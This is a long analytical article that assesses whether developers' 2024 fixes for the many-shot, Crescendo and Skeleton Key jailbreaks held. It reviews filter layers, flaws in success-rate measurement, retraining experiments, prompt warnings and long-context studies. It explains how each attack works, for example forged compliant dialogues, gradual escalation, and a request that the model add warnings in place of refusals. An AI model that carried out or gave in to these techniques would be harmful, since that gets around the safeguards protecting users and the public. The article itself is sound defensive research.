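# Did the fixes hold? Many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Skeleton Key after disclosure

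## The three disclosures and the fixes they announced

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, from profanity to a recipe for explosives. The attacker is normally a user with legitimate access to the system. In the Microsoft article *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks*, Ho (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect attacks, in which an outsider hides instructions in something like an email for someone else's AI assistant to process.

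In 2024 two companies published three jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April. Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistants and hosts other companies' models on its Azure cloud, described Crescendo the same month and Skeleton Key on 26 June. Both companies warned other developers before publishing, and both said they had already added mitigations to their own products. It is hard to check whether those mitigations held, because a fix can go in several places in a chat product and the usual measure of a jailbreak's success is easy to misread.

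### The layers around a chat model

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous general collection, and it picks up dangerous knowledge in the process. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, so changing that training means changing the model itself. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the standard method, which combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for good answers of its own. Both use a format that labels each piece of text as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and the model learns to treat the labels differently. The labels matter here because many-shot jailbreaking forges the assistant's side of a conversation, while Skeleton Key tries to override the system's.

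The system message is a set of standing instructions that the company running an application places before every conversation. The company can rewrite it in a minute, but it is only text, and the model may not follow it when a user urges it to do otherwise.

Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks what the user sends and can block it before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful answer that the model failed to refuse. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) reports trying Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini chat service. The underlying Gemini Pro model complied on all ten test tasks, but an output filter intervened afterwards on two of them.

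In account monitoring, the provider looks for repeated signs of misuse across many conversations and can act against whoever is responsible. This does little about a single successful attempt, but it makes repeated attempts increasingly risky for the attacker.

Not everyone faces all of these layers. Someone who downloads an open model such as Meta's Llama and runs it at home faces only the safety training. A programmer who reaches a model through its API (the interface for software) can often write the system message, which the user of a chat website can't.

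### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's strength as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of target requests, for which a judge rules that the jailbreak worked. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare these rates without justification.

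The biggest trap in comparing attack success rates is the number of tries. If a request gets through with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. An earlier study used 392 responses per request for its own method but only one for a rival, and reported success rates of 89% and 31% respectively on Llama 2 13B.

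In the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues ran each of 50 requests ten times against GPT-4 and reported two success rates. The average success rate was 56.2%, while 98% of the requests (49 of 50) succeeded in at least one run. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one success and has time to retry. Either figure can be used to compare a system before and after a fix, as long as it is the same one both times.

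Simply repeating a request can work surprisingly often. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that made its output very random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the study that supplied the requests, the best dedicated jailbreak had scored 88%, with a slightly different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful (one was for tips on using adult dating apps), which inflates the success rate of every method.

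The judge's mistakes also affect the measured failure rate. If a system's true failure rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe answers it wrongly marks as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail exactly half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, only because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems. Similarly, a fix can change a product's measured rate without changing its true rate, if it changes how the product's refusals look.

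Anthropic's researchers measured many-shot jailbreaking with a classifier that detects refusals. The Crescendo team used GPT-4 as a judge, ran GPT-4 again to check the judge's reasoning, and manually reviewed the highest-scoring results. Microsoft published no success rate or number of tries for Skeleton Key, so later tests of it have no baseline for comparison.

### The attacks

**Many-shot jailbreaking** fills a long prompt with invented dialogues, called "shots", in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. The attack became practical because context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models, according to Anthropic's announcement of the attack, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The accompanying paper, *Many-shot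 Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), found that the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for all five models tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The plain version needs API access, since chat websites don't let users insert a fake history.

**Crescendo** works up to a forbidden request gradually, usually in fewer than ten turns. It opens with a harmless question, and each later question builds on the model's last reply. SC Media's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method* dates the paper to 2 April 2024, the same day as Anthropic's post. Microsoft published its own announcement on 11 April. Working by hand, with at most four attempts per task, Russinovich and colleagues succeeded in 69 of 70 pairings of chat system and task,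 counting two that Gemini's output filter caught.

In a **Skeleton Key** attack, the user asks the model to change its rules so that it adds a warning to harmful content instead of refusing to produce it. Once the model agrees, the user can request anything directly. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models on which this worked in April and May 2024, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, and reports that they complied fully with requests on subjects from explosives to self-harm. The seven included GPT-4o. The older GPT-4 resisted unless the request to change its rules was in the system message, which was open to API users but not to ordinary chat users.

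### What the companies had actually deployed

Anthropic's claim is the vaguest of the three. It wrote that it had "implemented mitigations on our systems" but never named them. Most of its discussion concerns experiments. Fine-tuning the model to refuse many-shot jailbreaking prompts only delayed the jailbreak. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic described prompt-based methods as something it was still looking into, including for the then-new Claude 3 models, and did not attribute that reduction to the mitigations it had deployed.

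*How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* (2024) reported that Microsoft had responded to Crescendo with software updates to the technology behind its AI products, including Copilot. It described an input filter that takes in the whole conversation and a separate detection model called AI Watchdog, which SC Media reported as covering both inputs and outputs. More complex mitigations still needed research. The phrase "software updates" leaves unclear whether the language model itself had changed. Microsoft was more candid in a general post on jailbreaks in June 2024, which said of a Crescendo example that the company's safety filters now dealt with the problem but that "AI models are still susceptible to it". On that account, the protection was in the filters, and a model reached without them lacked it.

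Microsoft said it had addressed Skeleton Key on the models it manages in Azure by using Prompt Shields, its input filter for detecting jailbreaks, and had again updated the technology behind Copilot. Davalos (2024), in *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, had reported the launch of Prompt Shields in late March, before the Skeleton Key tests began, and Microsoft did not explain what, if anything, it had since changed in the filter. The filter was on by default for models that Azure hosts as a service, with an adjustable threshold that Microsoft advised customers to set as strictly as possible. Microsoft also gave customers building their own applications a list of recommended layers of protection, which help only if customers adopt them.

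| Jailbreak, developer and date | Kind of fix | Layer | Products covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, Anthropic, 2 April 2024 | Unnamed mitigations | Unspecified | Anthropic's "systems" | Deployed |
| | Classifying and modifying prompts | Input, before the model | None named; Claude 3 under consideration | Under study |
| Crescendo, Microsoft, 11 April 2024 | Software updates | Unspecified in April; safety filters, according to the June post | Microsoft's AI products, including Copilot | Deployed |
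| | Filter covering the whole conversation | Input filter | No specific list | Described as in use |
| | AI Watchdog | Input and output filters | Azure AI Content Safety given as an example | Described as in use |
| | More complex mitigations | Undecided | None | Under study |
| Skeleton Key, Microsoft, 26 June 2024 | Prompt Shields | Input filter | Models that Microsoft manages in Azure | Deployed |
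| | Software updates | Unspecified | Microsoft's AI products, including Copilot | Deployed |
| | Input and output filtering, system message, abuse monitoring | All except safety training | Customers' own applications | Recommended |

The table has no rows for OpenAI, Google or Meta, although all three companies' models were vulnerable to at least one of these attacks. Anil and colleagues mention a disclosure meeting with many model providers. Russinovich and colleagues reported Crescendo to five companies and allowed three months before publication; one organisation, which they don't name, worked with them to improve its filters. Microsoft also told the affected vendors about Skeleton Key. But none of the three announcements describes what those other vendors fixed. A later success against GPT-4o or Gemini therefore shows that the attack still works there, but not that a fix failed, since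 nobody has said there was one.

### Four things "it held" can mean

A claim that a fix held could be an answer to any of these questions, and they get harder as they go.

1. **Does it stop the attack as published?** A tester replays the original attack against the fixed product. Microsoft added both Crescendo and Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems, so this check is cheap. Passing it may mean only that a filter recognises a familiar text.

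2. **Does it stop variants?** Anil and colleagues found that many-shot prompts kept working when they changed the formatting of the dialogues, and if anything worked better. Combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of shots it needed. Anthropic said it was watching for variations that might evade detection, which is a fair sign that it expected some.

3. **Does it stop an attacker who adapts to it?** An adaptive attack is one that its author revises in response to the particular defence. Crescendo's automated version already does a little of this: after a refusal or a block, it withdraws the question and tries another wording, up to ten times. The arithmetic of repeated tries bites hardest here. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 will probably lose to someone who can make 400 independent ones, unless account monitoring cuts them off.

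4. **Does it stop the same attack on later models?** A company can keep a filter in place when it swaps the model behind it, whereas each new model needs safety training of its own. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer shots, so progress in capability could make this jailbreak easier. If a later model does resist, the credit may not belong to the 2024 fix at all, because its developer will have changed a great many other things in between.

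## Retraining models to resist many-shot jailbreaking

Safety training stays with the model wherever it is used, so if developers could train a jailbreak away, they would need to worry much less about filters. Anthropic tried this with many-shot jailbreaking before publishing the attack, and found that retraining only delayed the jailbreak. In 2025, two researchers got a much better result with one of Meta's open models, but it isn't immediately clear whether the two findings conflict.

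### How examples in a prompt override training

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model. If a user pastes a list of English words with their French translations and then adds one more English word, the model will supply the French. The same ability improves performance on arithmetic, summaries and tasks the user has just made up.

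A many-shot jailbreak exploits this ability. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) interprets the jailbreak's invented dialogues as something like temporary fine-tuning, in which each dialogue moves the model's internal representation of the final request further from refusal.

Anthropic gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six ordinary test sets, covering subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense. The model's predictions improved with the number of examples, following the same kind of curve as the jailbreak. If the jailbreak relies on the same mechanism as the useful ability to learn from examples, training the vulnerability away may also damage that ability.

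### The power law

Success rates are a poor measure of how a many-shot attack strengthens as shots are added, because they stay near zero at first and then climb. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 2.0 gave almost no harmful answers to violent or hateful requests with up to 16 shots, but it gave them about 4% of the time with 32 shots and 39% with 205. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can be done even when the model would almost never produce that answer.

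They reported this as a negative log-probability. A certain answer scores 0, an answer with a probability of 10% scores about 2.3, and one with a probability of 1% scores about 4.6, so lower scores are worse for the defender. Averaged over many questions, the scores fitted this formula:

average negative log-probability after *n* shots = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

- *n* is the number of shots.
- *C*, the intercept, sets how high the curve starts. A higher *C* means that the model is safer before the examples have had much effect.
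- *α*, the exponent, sets how fast the curve falls as the attacker adds shots. A lower *α* slows the attack.
- *K* is a floor, which the curve approaches but never goes below.

The formula has no finite value at zero shots, and *C* + *K* is the score at one shot. Anthropic still treats the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples, and an appendix to its paper gives a modified formula that works at zero shots.

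Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack becomes dangerous once the average score falls to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. If *K* is 0, the score reaches 1 when *C* · *n*^(−*α*) = 1, or *n* = *C*^(1/*α*). The table shows the effect of a defender changing one number at a time. The prompt lengths assume 125 tokens per shot, roughly the size of the examples in the 2025 study.

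| Defender's change | *C* | *α* | *K* | Shots needed | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 102 | 13,000 |
| Double *C* | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 1,024 | 128,000 |
| Halve *α* | 4 | 0.15 | 0 | 10,300 | 1.3 million |
| Raise *K* to half the threshold | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1,024 | 128,000 |
| Raise *K* above the threshold | 4 | 0.3 | Over 1 | Never enough | None |

Doubling *C* makes the attack ten times longer, but the resulting 128,000 tokens would fit easily into the million-token context windows that some models already had in 2024. Halving *α* makes the attack about a hundred times longer.

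Anthropic accepted that raising the intercept might be enough for a product with a limited context window. But combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again. In the invented case, if the combination halved *C*, an attack that training had pushed out to 1,024 shots would again need only 102. Larger models are also more vulnerable because they have a higher exponent, *α*. The larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from examples, so they needed fewer shots. In the invented case, a rise in *α* from 0.3 to 0.4 would cut the number of shots from 102 to 32.

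### Anthropic's experiments in 2024

The simplest hope was that more ordinary safety training would solve the problem. Anthropic measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and again during reinforcement learning, on harmless questions where the jailbreak aimed to draw out insults and, for reinforcement learning, on requests for help with deception as well. The intercept rose as training went on, and the exponent didn't fall. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but this looks like a slip, since the same sentence has harmful answers becoming less likely at zero shots.)

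Reinforcement learning can change how random a model's answers are overall, which could have produced the rise in scores without making the model any safer. When the researchers varied the randomness setting directly, the effect was much smaller than the rise they had seen.

They then trained on the attack itself. Their supervised training set covered all eight combinations of harmless or harmful example questions, example answers and final questions, always followed by a harmless final answer. The training prompts had one to ten shots, and the test prompts had up to 30. The training was substantial, with published curves covering more than a billion tokens. As before, the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed.

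A second measurement helps explain why. When the examples in the prompt showed harmless behaviour, adding more of them eventually made no difference, because the model had already learned to answer that way. Adding more harmful examples still made harmful answers steadily more likely. The training had changed the model's default behaviour, but the model could still learn a different behaviour from the prompt.

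In the targeted reinforcement learning test, the researchers replaced the usual harmful requests with many-shot attacks of up to ten shots, so the model lost reward whenever an attack worked. The result was much the same, and it didn't depend much on the share of training prompts that were attacks. The April 2024 version of the paper says the model was Claude Instant, while the later conference version says it was a smaller Claude 2.0 model. *K* didn't change significantly in any of the experiments, so training hadn't created a useful floor either.

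The conclusion that this kind of training fails against arbitrarily long prompts is partly an extrapolation, because the targeted supervised test stopped at 30 shots and measured probabilities, not the model's answers. But Anthropic's announcement reported that harmful outputs "eventually appeared" after fine-tuning. Anthropic never presented retraining as its fix, so later successful attacks on retrained models don't show that its claim was wrong. It also left open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of training would work better.

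### A better result on a small model

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery reported that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, flattened the curve as well as raising it.

Panickssery was already familiar with the problem. The April 2024 version of Anthropic's paper lists a Nina Rimsky and notes that she was looking for other mitigations against the attack. The conference version lists a Nina Panickssery instead and leaves the rest of the author list unchanged, so they are almost certainly the same person. The 2025 study is therefore not fully independent, although her earlier involvement might, if anything, have made her slower to contradict Anthropic's result. A more ordinary concern is that she and Ackerman were testing their own fix.

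Their fix had two parts. The first was input sanitization, where the company hosting a model strips the special labels for "user" and "assistant" out of whatever the user sends. An attacker can still write a fake dialogue, but has to invent other labels for the speakers. The researchers simulated the effect of this filter by giving the model attacks with made-up labels, but didn't build the filter itself.

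The second part was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing, or answering politely after its earlier replies had been insults. Half of these attacks used the real labels and half used invented ones. Attacks involving harmful questions had 8 to 49 shots, and those involving insults had 8 to 65. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which Ackerman and Panickssery included to preserve the model's conversational skills and its ability to learn from prompts.

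They tested the model on four datasets, and had trained it on different examples from two of them. The table gives the slope of the harmful answer's score against the number of shots, with both on logarithmic scales. A negative slope means more shots help the attacker, zero means they make no difference, and a positive slope means they make the attack less effective. The slopes seem to be per doubling of the number of shots, because the published slopes, intercepts and final scores agree only on that reading.

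| Dataset | Used in training? | Labels stripped, no retraining | Retrained, labels left in | Retrained, labels stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | Yes | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | No | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | No | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | Yes | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Retraining removed the downward slope on three of the four datasets. Oddly, the slope remained on one of the two datasets used for training.

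They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge the model's replies at the greatest length tested (48 shots for three datasets and 28 for the other). Before retraining, with the real labels in place, the judges accepted about 55% of replies on the first set of harmful questions, 71% on the second and just under 80% on the third, but only 3% or 4% on insults. After retraining, they accepted at least 96% on every dataset. On the first set, the retrained model did about as well under attack as it did with no attack.

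Stripping the labels brought all three sets of harmful questions to 99% or better without retraining the model. It helped much less with insults, where one judge accepted 27% of replies and the other 46%. The model gave only one reply to each of 100 questions per dataset, at the least random setting, so the test doesn't measure how well it would resist an attacker who keeps retrying.

### What the retraining cost

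A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing everything, so Ackerman and Panickssery checked for over-refusal. They used 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous, all from OR-Bench, a public test set. The retrained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than before, and at least as many of the harmful ones. It was also just as good at learning from examples to label strings of ones and zeros as odd or even. This partly addresses Anthropic's concern about damaging in-context learning, but one artificial task isn't enough to rule out damage.

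On a general test of conversation, the retrained model scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original 7.85, a difference well within the margin of error. But in long, harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. The retrained model's replies weren't inappropriate, but they had lost some of the explanatory style that people expect from a chat assistant. The researchers thought more varied training data would fix this.

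The researchers also tried a version of the training that they decided not to pursue. They normally trained the model only on its final, well-behaved reply. Also training it on the fake assistant's harmful replies earlier in the prompt made the slopes even flatter, and the other tests still looked good, but the researchers judged the risk of teaching the model harmful behaviour too great. Their caution seems right, since a flat slope alone isn't enough reason to trust a model.

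### The context window was larger than the study assumed

The study's most serious limitation is the length of its prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and acknowledge that this is small. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 supports up to 128,000 tokens, and they ran tests up to that length, so the 8,192-token limit came from the experiment rather than the model.

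*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* estimates that on the first set of harmful questions, where the slope was still negative after retraining, jailbreaks would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. The paper describes this as around four times the length of the model's context window, which would make the prompt too long to fit. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the prompt would fill only a quarter of it.

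The projection is rough because it extends a line fitted to at most 48 shots and bases the danger threshold on a handful of measurements. The researchers suggest that training on longer attacks might deal with any later failure. Still, by their own figures, they had delayed the jailbreak on that dataset, as Anthropic had predicted.

### Do the two results conflict?

Swapping, translating or replacing the speaker labels hadn't weakened the attack on Claude 2.0, which seems to cast doubt on stripping labels as a defense. Anthropic's researchers also examined a model's internal representations as it read conversations that used "banana" and "orange" as the speakers' names. Over the first few exchanges, its representations of those words came to line up with the ones it normally used for "user" and "assistant".

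Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama-3.1-8B resisted the invented labels partly because it was too weak to interpret them. If they are right, stripping labels works best as a defence for weak models and may do little for leading ones.

The disagreement about retraining is harder to resolve. The amount of training can't explain it, because the later study used 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each. That is at most 33 million tokens, a small fraction of what Anthropic used. The difference in how the two teams scored harmful answers probably can't explain it either. Anthropic summed the scores for every token in an answer and the later study averaged them, but for answers of similar length, this difference shifts the whole curve without changing its slope on a logarithmic plot.

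Prompt length may better explain the difference in results. Anthropic trained on attacks of up to ten shots and tested at up to three times that length. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as the ones they tested, so they didn't test whether the resistance extended to longer prompts. But length can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's curves also covered the short prompts it had trained on, and it reported no flattening there.

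Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels in their training data, writing that without those examples the fine-tuned model doesn't generalise beyond its training set. That may well explain why their model also resisted new datasets. It is a less convincing explanation of Anthropic's failure, because Anthropic saw the slope persist even on the standard kind of attack it had trained on.

It is also possible that the 2025 study changed something other than *α*. Its researchers fitted a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and a higher floor *K* would flatten that line just as a lower exponent would. Which of the two changed hardly matters to a defender, because Anthropic had said that an effective solution should either raise *K* or lower *α*. But a flatter line doesn't prove that *α* is smaller, and extending the line to longer prompts is riskier than it looks.

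The two results probably don't conflict much. Anthropic showed that one retraining method didn't stop larger models from learning harmful behaviour from a prompt, while Ackerman and Panickssery showed that another mostly did on a small model over a few dozen shots. The 2025 study doesn't show that its method would work on a model as capable as Claude 2.0, let alone a current one.

### Meta had already tried to fix this model

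Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking before Ackerman and Panickssery used it as their starting point. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported fine-tuning its models on examples of safe behaviour following unsafe demonstrations, a method close to the one they used later. Meta said this effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks.

Yet when Ackerman and Panickssery attacked the released model with 48 shots, it gave unacceptable replies to nearly half of one set of harmful questions and insulted the user almost every time. Meta had ended its many-shot prompts with a request unrelated to the earlier messages, while Ackerman and Panickssery took the final question from the same dataset as the examples. This difference probably matters, because Anthropic had found that attacks are generally weaker when the final request is on a different topic. Meta's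 fix may have worked on Meta's test, but it failed against a more direct version of the same attack. This is the clearest case of a developer claiming to have trained the vulnerability away, since Anthropic made no such claim.

### Evidence from longer prompts

Later research supports Anthropic's pessimism more than the idea that retraining has solved the problem. In controlled experiments, Arora, Jurafsky, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used standard safety-training methods to suppress a behaviour that a model already had, then tried to bring it back with examples in the prompt. They proposed a different formula from Anthropic's, with separate terms for the probability the model initially assigns to a task and how efficiently it learns from each example. The formula accurately predicted when the suppressed behaviour would return. If training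 mainly lowers the initial probability, enough examples can still restore the behaviour.

Kim and colleagues came closest to testing the 2025 result with longer prompts. They measured attack success rates on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 clearly harmful requests and repeating each experiment five times with the examples in a different order. In most of their experiments, they also added an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, so those success rates can't be attributed to the examples alone.

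The success rate peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, then rose sharply again near the 128,000-token limit. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompts became very long. This doesn't refute Anthropic's power law, which describes log-probabilities rather than success rates, but it is a good reason to distrust any forecast for 128,000 tokens based on prompts of 8,000.

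Kim and colleagues also found that the content of the examples mattered little. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless filler text. They concluded that training a model on harmful dialogues may be the wrong defence, because the weakness comes from the length of the prompt. This challenges the method in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, which relies on showing the model long runs of harmful or insulting replies. But they tested the models as released, without Ackerman and Panickssery's extra training, so their tests don't show whether that training would have helped.

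## Warnings added to the prompt, and later long-context tests

A company that can't train a weakness out of its model can still change the text the model receives. The best-known figure about any of the 2024 fixes, Anthropic's reduction of the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, came from a small experiment that added a warning to the prompt of one model.

### Where the figure comes from

Anthropic's researchers compared two ways of changing a prompt before the model read it. They tested both on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, with attacks of 8 to 205 shots.

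An earlier study had proposed the in-context defence, which copies the attacker's method but fills the prompt with examples of refusals. The many-shot researchers tested it by placing 20 harmful questions before the attack, each followed by an actual refusal from Claude 2.0. This lowered the success rate of a 205-shot attack only from 61% to 54%.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" introduced the cautionary warning defence, which places a warning before the attack and a one-line reminder after the final question. The warning said that the coming question might try to trick Claude into going against its core values and that Claude should feel free to refuse, but that the question might also be harmless. The reminder told Claude to reply only if this didn't conflict with its principles. With both in place, the 205-shot attack worked 2% of the time, and the success rate was also low for shorter attacks.

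The paper is inconsistent about which requests produced these figures. Its main text attributes them to the "deception" requests in Anthropic's set of malicious uses, while an appendix describes 256 harmful questions from every category in the set. If the appendix is correct, 2% would be about five questions.

Every question in the test was harmful, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the warning would make Claude refuse harmless questions. A model that reads a warning about trickery before every question could well be more likely to refuse, for example, a nurse's question about overdoses. The researchers left measuring this effect for future work.

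It is also unclear how well the warning would hold up against an attacker who keeps retrying, because the published 2% success rate is consistent with two different cases. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 35 tries. But if the same few questions got through every time and the rest never did, retrying would not help.

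Anthropic's announcement described the successful approach as classifying and modifying prompts, and compared it to how the company identified questions about elections and added context. In the experiment, however, the researchers put the warning around every prompt without classifying any. A product that added the warning only to suspicious prompts would spare most users any side effects of the warning, but an attack that the classifier missed would reach the model without one. The available evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic deployed either version. The announcement didn't say, and in the trade press, Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* listed the method only among the approaches that Anthropic had "explored".

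### Why a warning might work, and where it might fail

The 205 compliant answers outnumbered the 20 refusals and were closer to the final question. More refusals might have helped, but the researchers thought it impractical for a defence to grow with the attack. A warning is an instruction rather than another example, so it doesn't need to outnumber the compliant answers, and the closing reminder is the last thing the model reads before it answers. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers always used the two warnings together, so their results don't show whether the closing one produced most of the effect.

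"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also reports only success rates for this defence, not log-probabilities. A success rate still low at 205 shots might mean that the warning stopped Claude from picking up the pattern, or only that the jailbreak needed more shots, as it did after retraining.

The warning may not work as well on other models. It refers to Claude's "core values" and "principles" without listing any, so it relies on earlier safety training to supply them. A model with weaker safety training would have less to draw on, and one that was worse at following instructions might fail to apply the warning in a prompt with hundreds of examples.

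The effect could also vary by topic. In Anthropic's insult tests, the question is harmless and only the answer is bad, but most of the warning is about how Claude should judge the question. The researchers didn't report trying the warning on that attack.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also doesn't report tests of the warning against the altered dialogue formats that had made the attack stronger, or against prompts that combined the attack with a second jailbreak. The most serious omission is a test against an attacker who knows about the warning and adapts to it. The warning is ordinary text, Anthropic published it in full, and the attacker writes everything between its two halves. The 2% figure therefore applies to an attacker who didn't know about the warning.

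### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic doesn't appear to have named the mitigations it deployed in April 2024. In May 2025, it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a report on the new models' abilities and safety) that Opus 4 acted on requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time when they came in many-shot prompts. The rate was almost exactly the same for earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3.

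Opus 3 belonged to the Claude 3 family, for which Anthropic was considering prompt-based mitigations when it announced the attack. After more than a year of work on new models, their own resistance was about the same on this test. The 25% can't be compared with the earlier 61% or 2%, because Anthropic said only that the test was drawn from its 2024 research and didn't give the number of shots.

The 25% figure describes how the model behaves, and a real user may face other safeguards, so it also doesn't prove that the deployed mitigations had failed. Anthropic made a similar point when it called the vulnerability concerning but argued that it didn't undermine the company's highest-stakes safety efforts, which all involve safeguards separate from the model. That is somewhat reassuring about the most dangerous misuse, but much less so about ordinary harmful advice, which was the subject of the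 test.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the system message on claude.ai, its chat website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system message. The improvement appeared in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, but it doesn't show that the instructions would work against hundreds of invented dialogues.

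The instructions also wouldn't stop the original attack, which takes place through the API. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, which publishes the system messages for its website and mobile apps, updates to them don't apply to the API. An honest API customer can write similar instructions, but an attacker with API access has no reason to.

Anthropic may also be doing something closer to what it described in 2024, though the evidence is weak. Codependent AI's *the truth about long conversation reminders*, a post on a personal blog, quotes what it describes as a leaked system message for Claude. According to the quotation, Anthropic may send Claude a reminder or warning when a user's message triggers a classifier, and one of the reminders is for long conversations. Anthropic would then be classifying messages and changing the prompt in response. The leak is unconfirmed, and the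 quotation doesn't mention many-shot jailbreaking.

### Long inputs can weaken safety by themselves

Two studies from 2025 suggest that much of a many-shot prompt's effect comes from its length. If so, a defence that screens for harmful dialogues would address only part of the problem.

Kim and colleagues tested both the original attack and this broader weakness. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, they filled 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful dialogues. Success rates depended mainly on the length in tokens. If the number of examples had mattered most, the version with 2,048 dialogues would have become dangerous at a much shorter length. On the Llama models, repeating a single exchange worked better than using a varied set of harmful ones, and repeating a harmless exchange worked particularly well.

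Anthropic had found that examples about discrimination alone didn't get Claude 2.0 to comply with requests about deception, while examples on a mixture of other topics worked as well as examples on deception. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed topics. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the disagreement, since they used public datasets and Anthropic generated new examples with a model that lacked safety training. If the attack works best with harmful material that the model hasn't seen before, it may be harder to carry out than Anthropic's results imply.

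They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after Meta trained it to act as an assistant. After training, the model was less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones, which it had resisted before. Meta's training included a defence against many-shot attacks, so it may have moved part of the weakness to harmless examples instead of removing it, but a comparison on one small model isn't enough to establish that.

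Kim and colleagues didn't test a warning or any other prompt-level defence. They left out most commercial models because built-in filters would have interfered with the results, and they ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with its filters off. They argued that prompt-level defences may be vulnerable, since attacks sometimes succeeded even with harmless instructions or examples. The worry is reasonable, but a harmless instruction isn't the same as a warning placed before and after the attack. They also published most of their success rates as curves without exact figures, so the results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

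Later in the year, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested the broader weakness without any harmful examples. They added long, harmless passages on related subjects to 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. A classifier judged whether each answer fulfilled the request, which is a stricter test than whether the model refused. They also ran many-shot jailbreaking for comparison.

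| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

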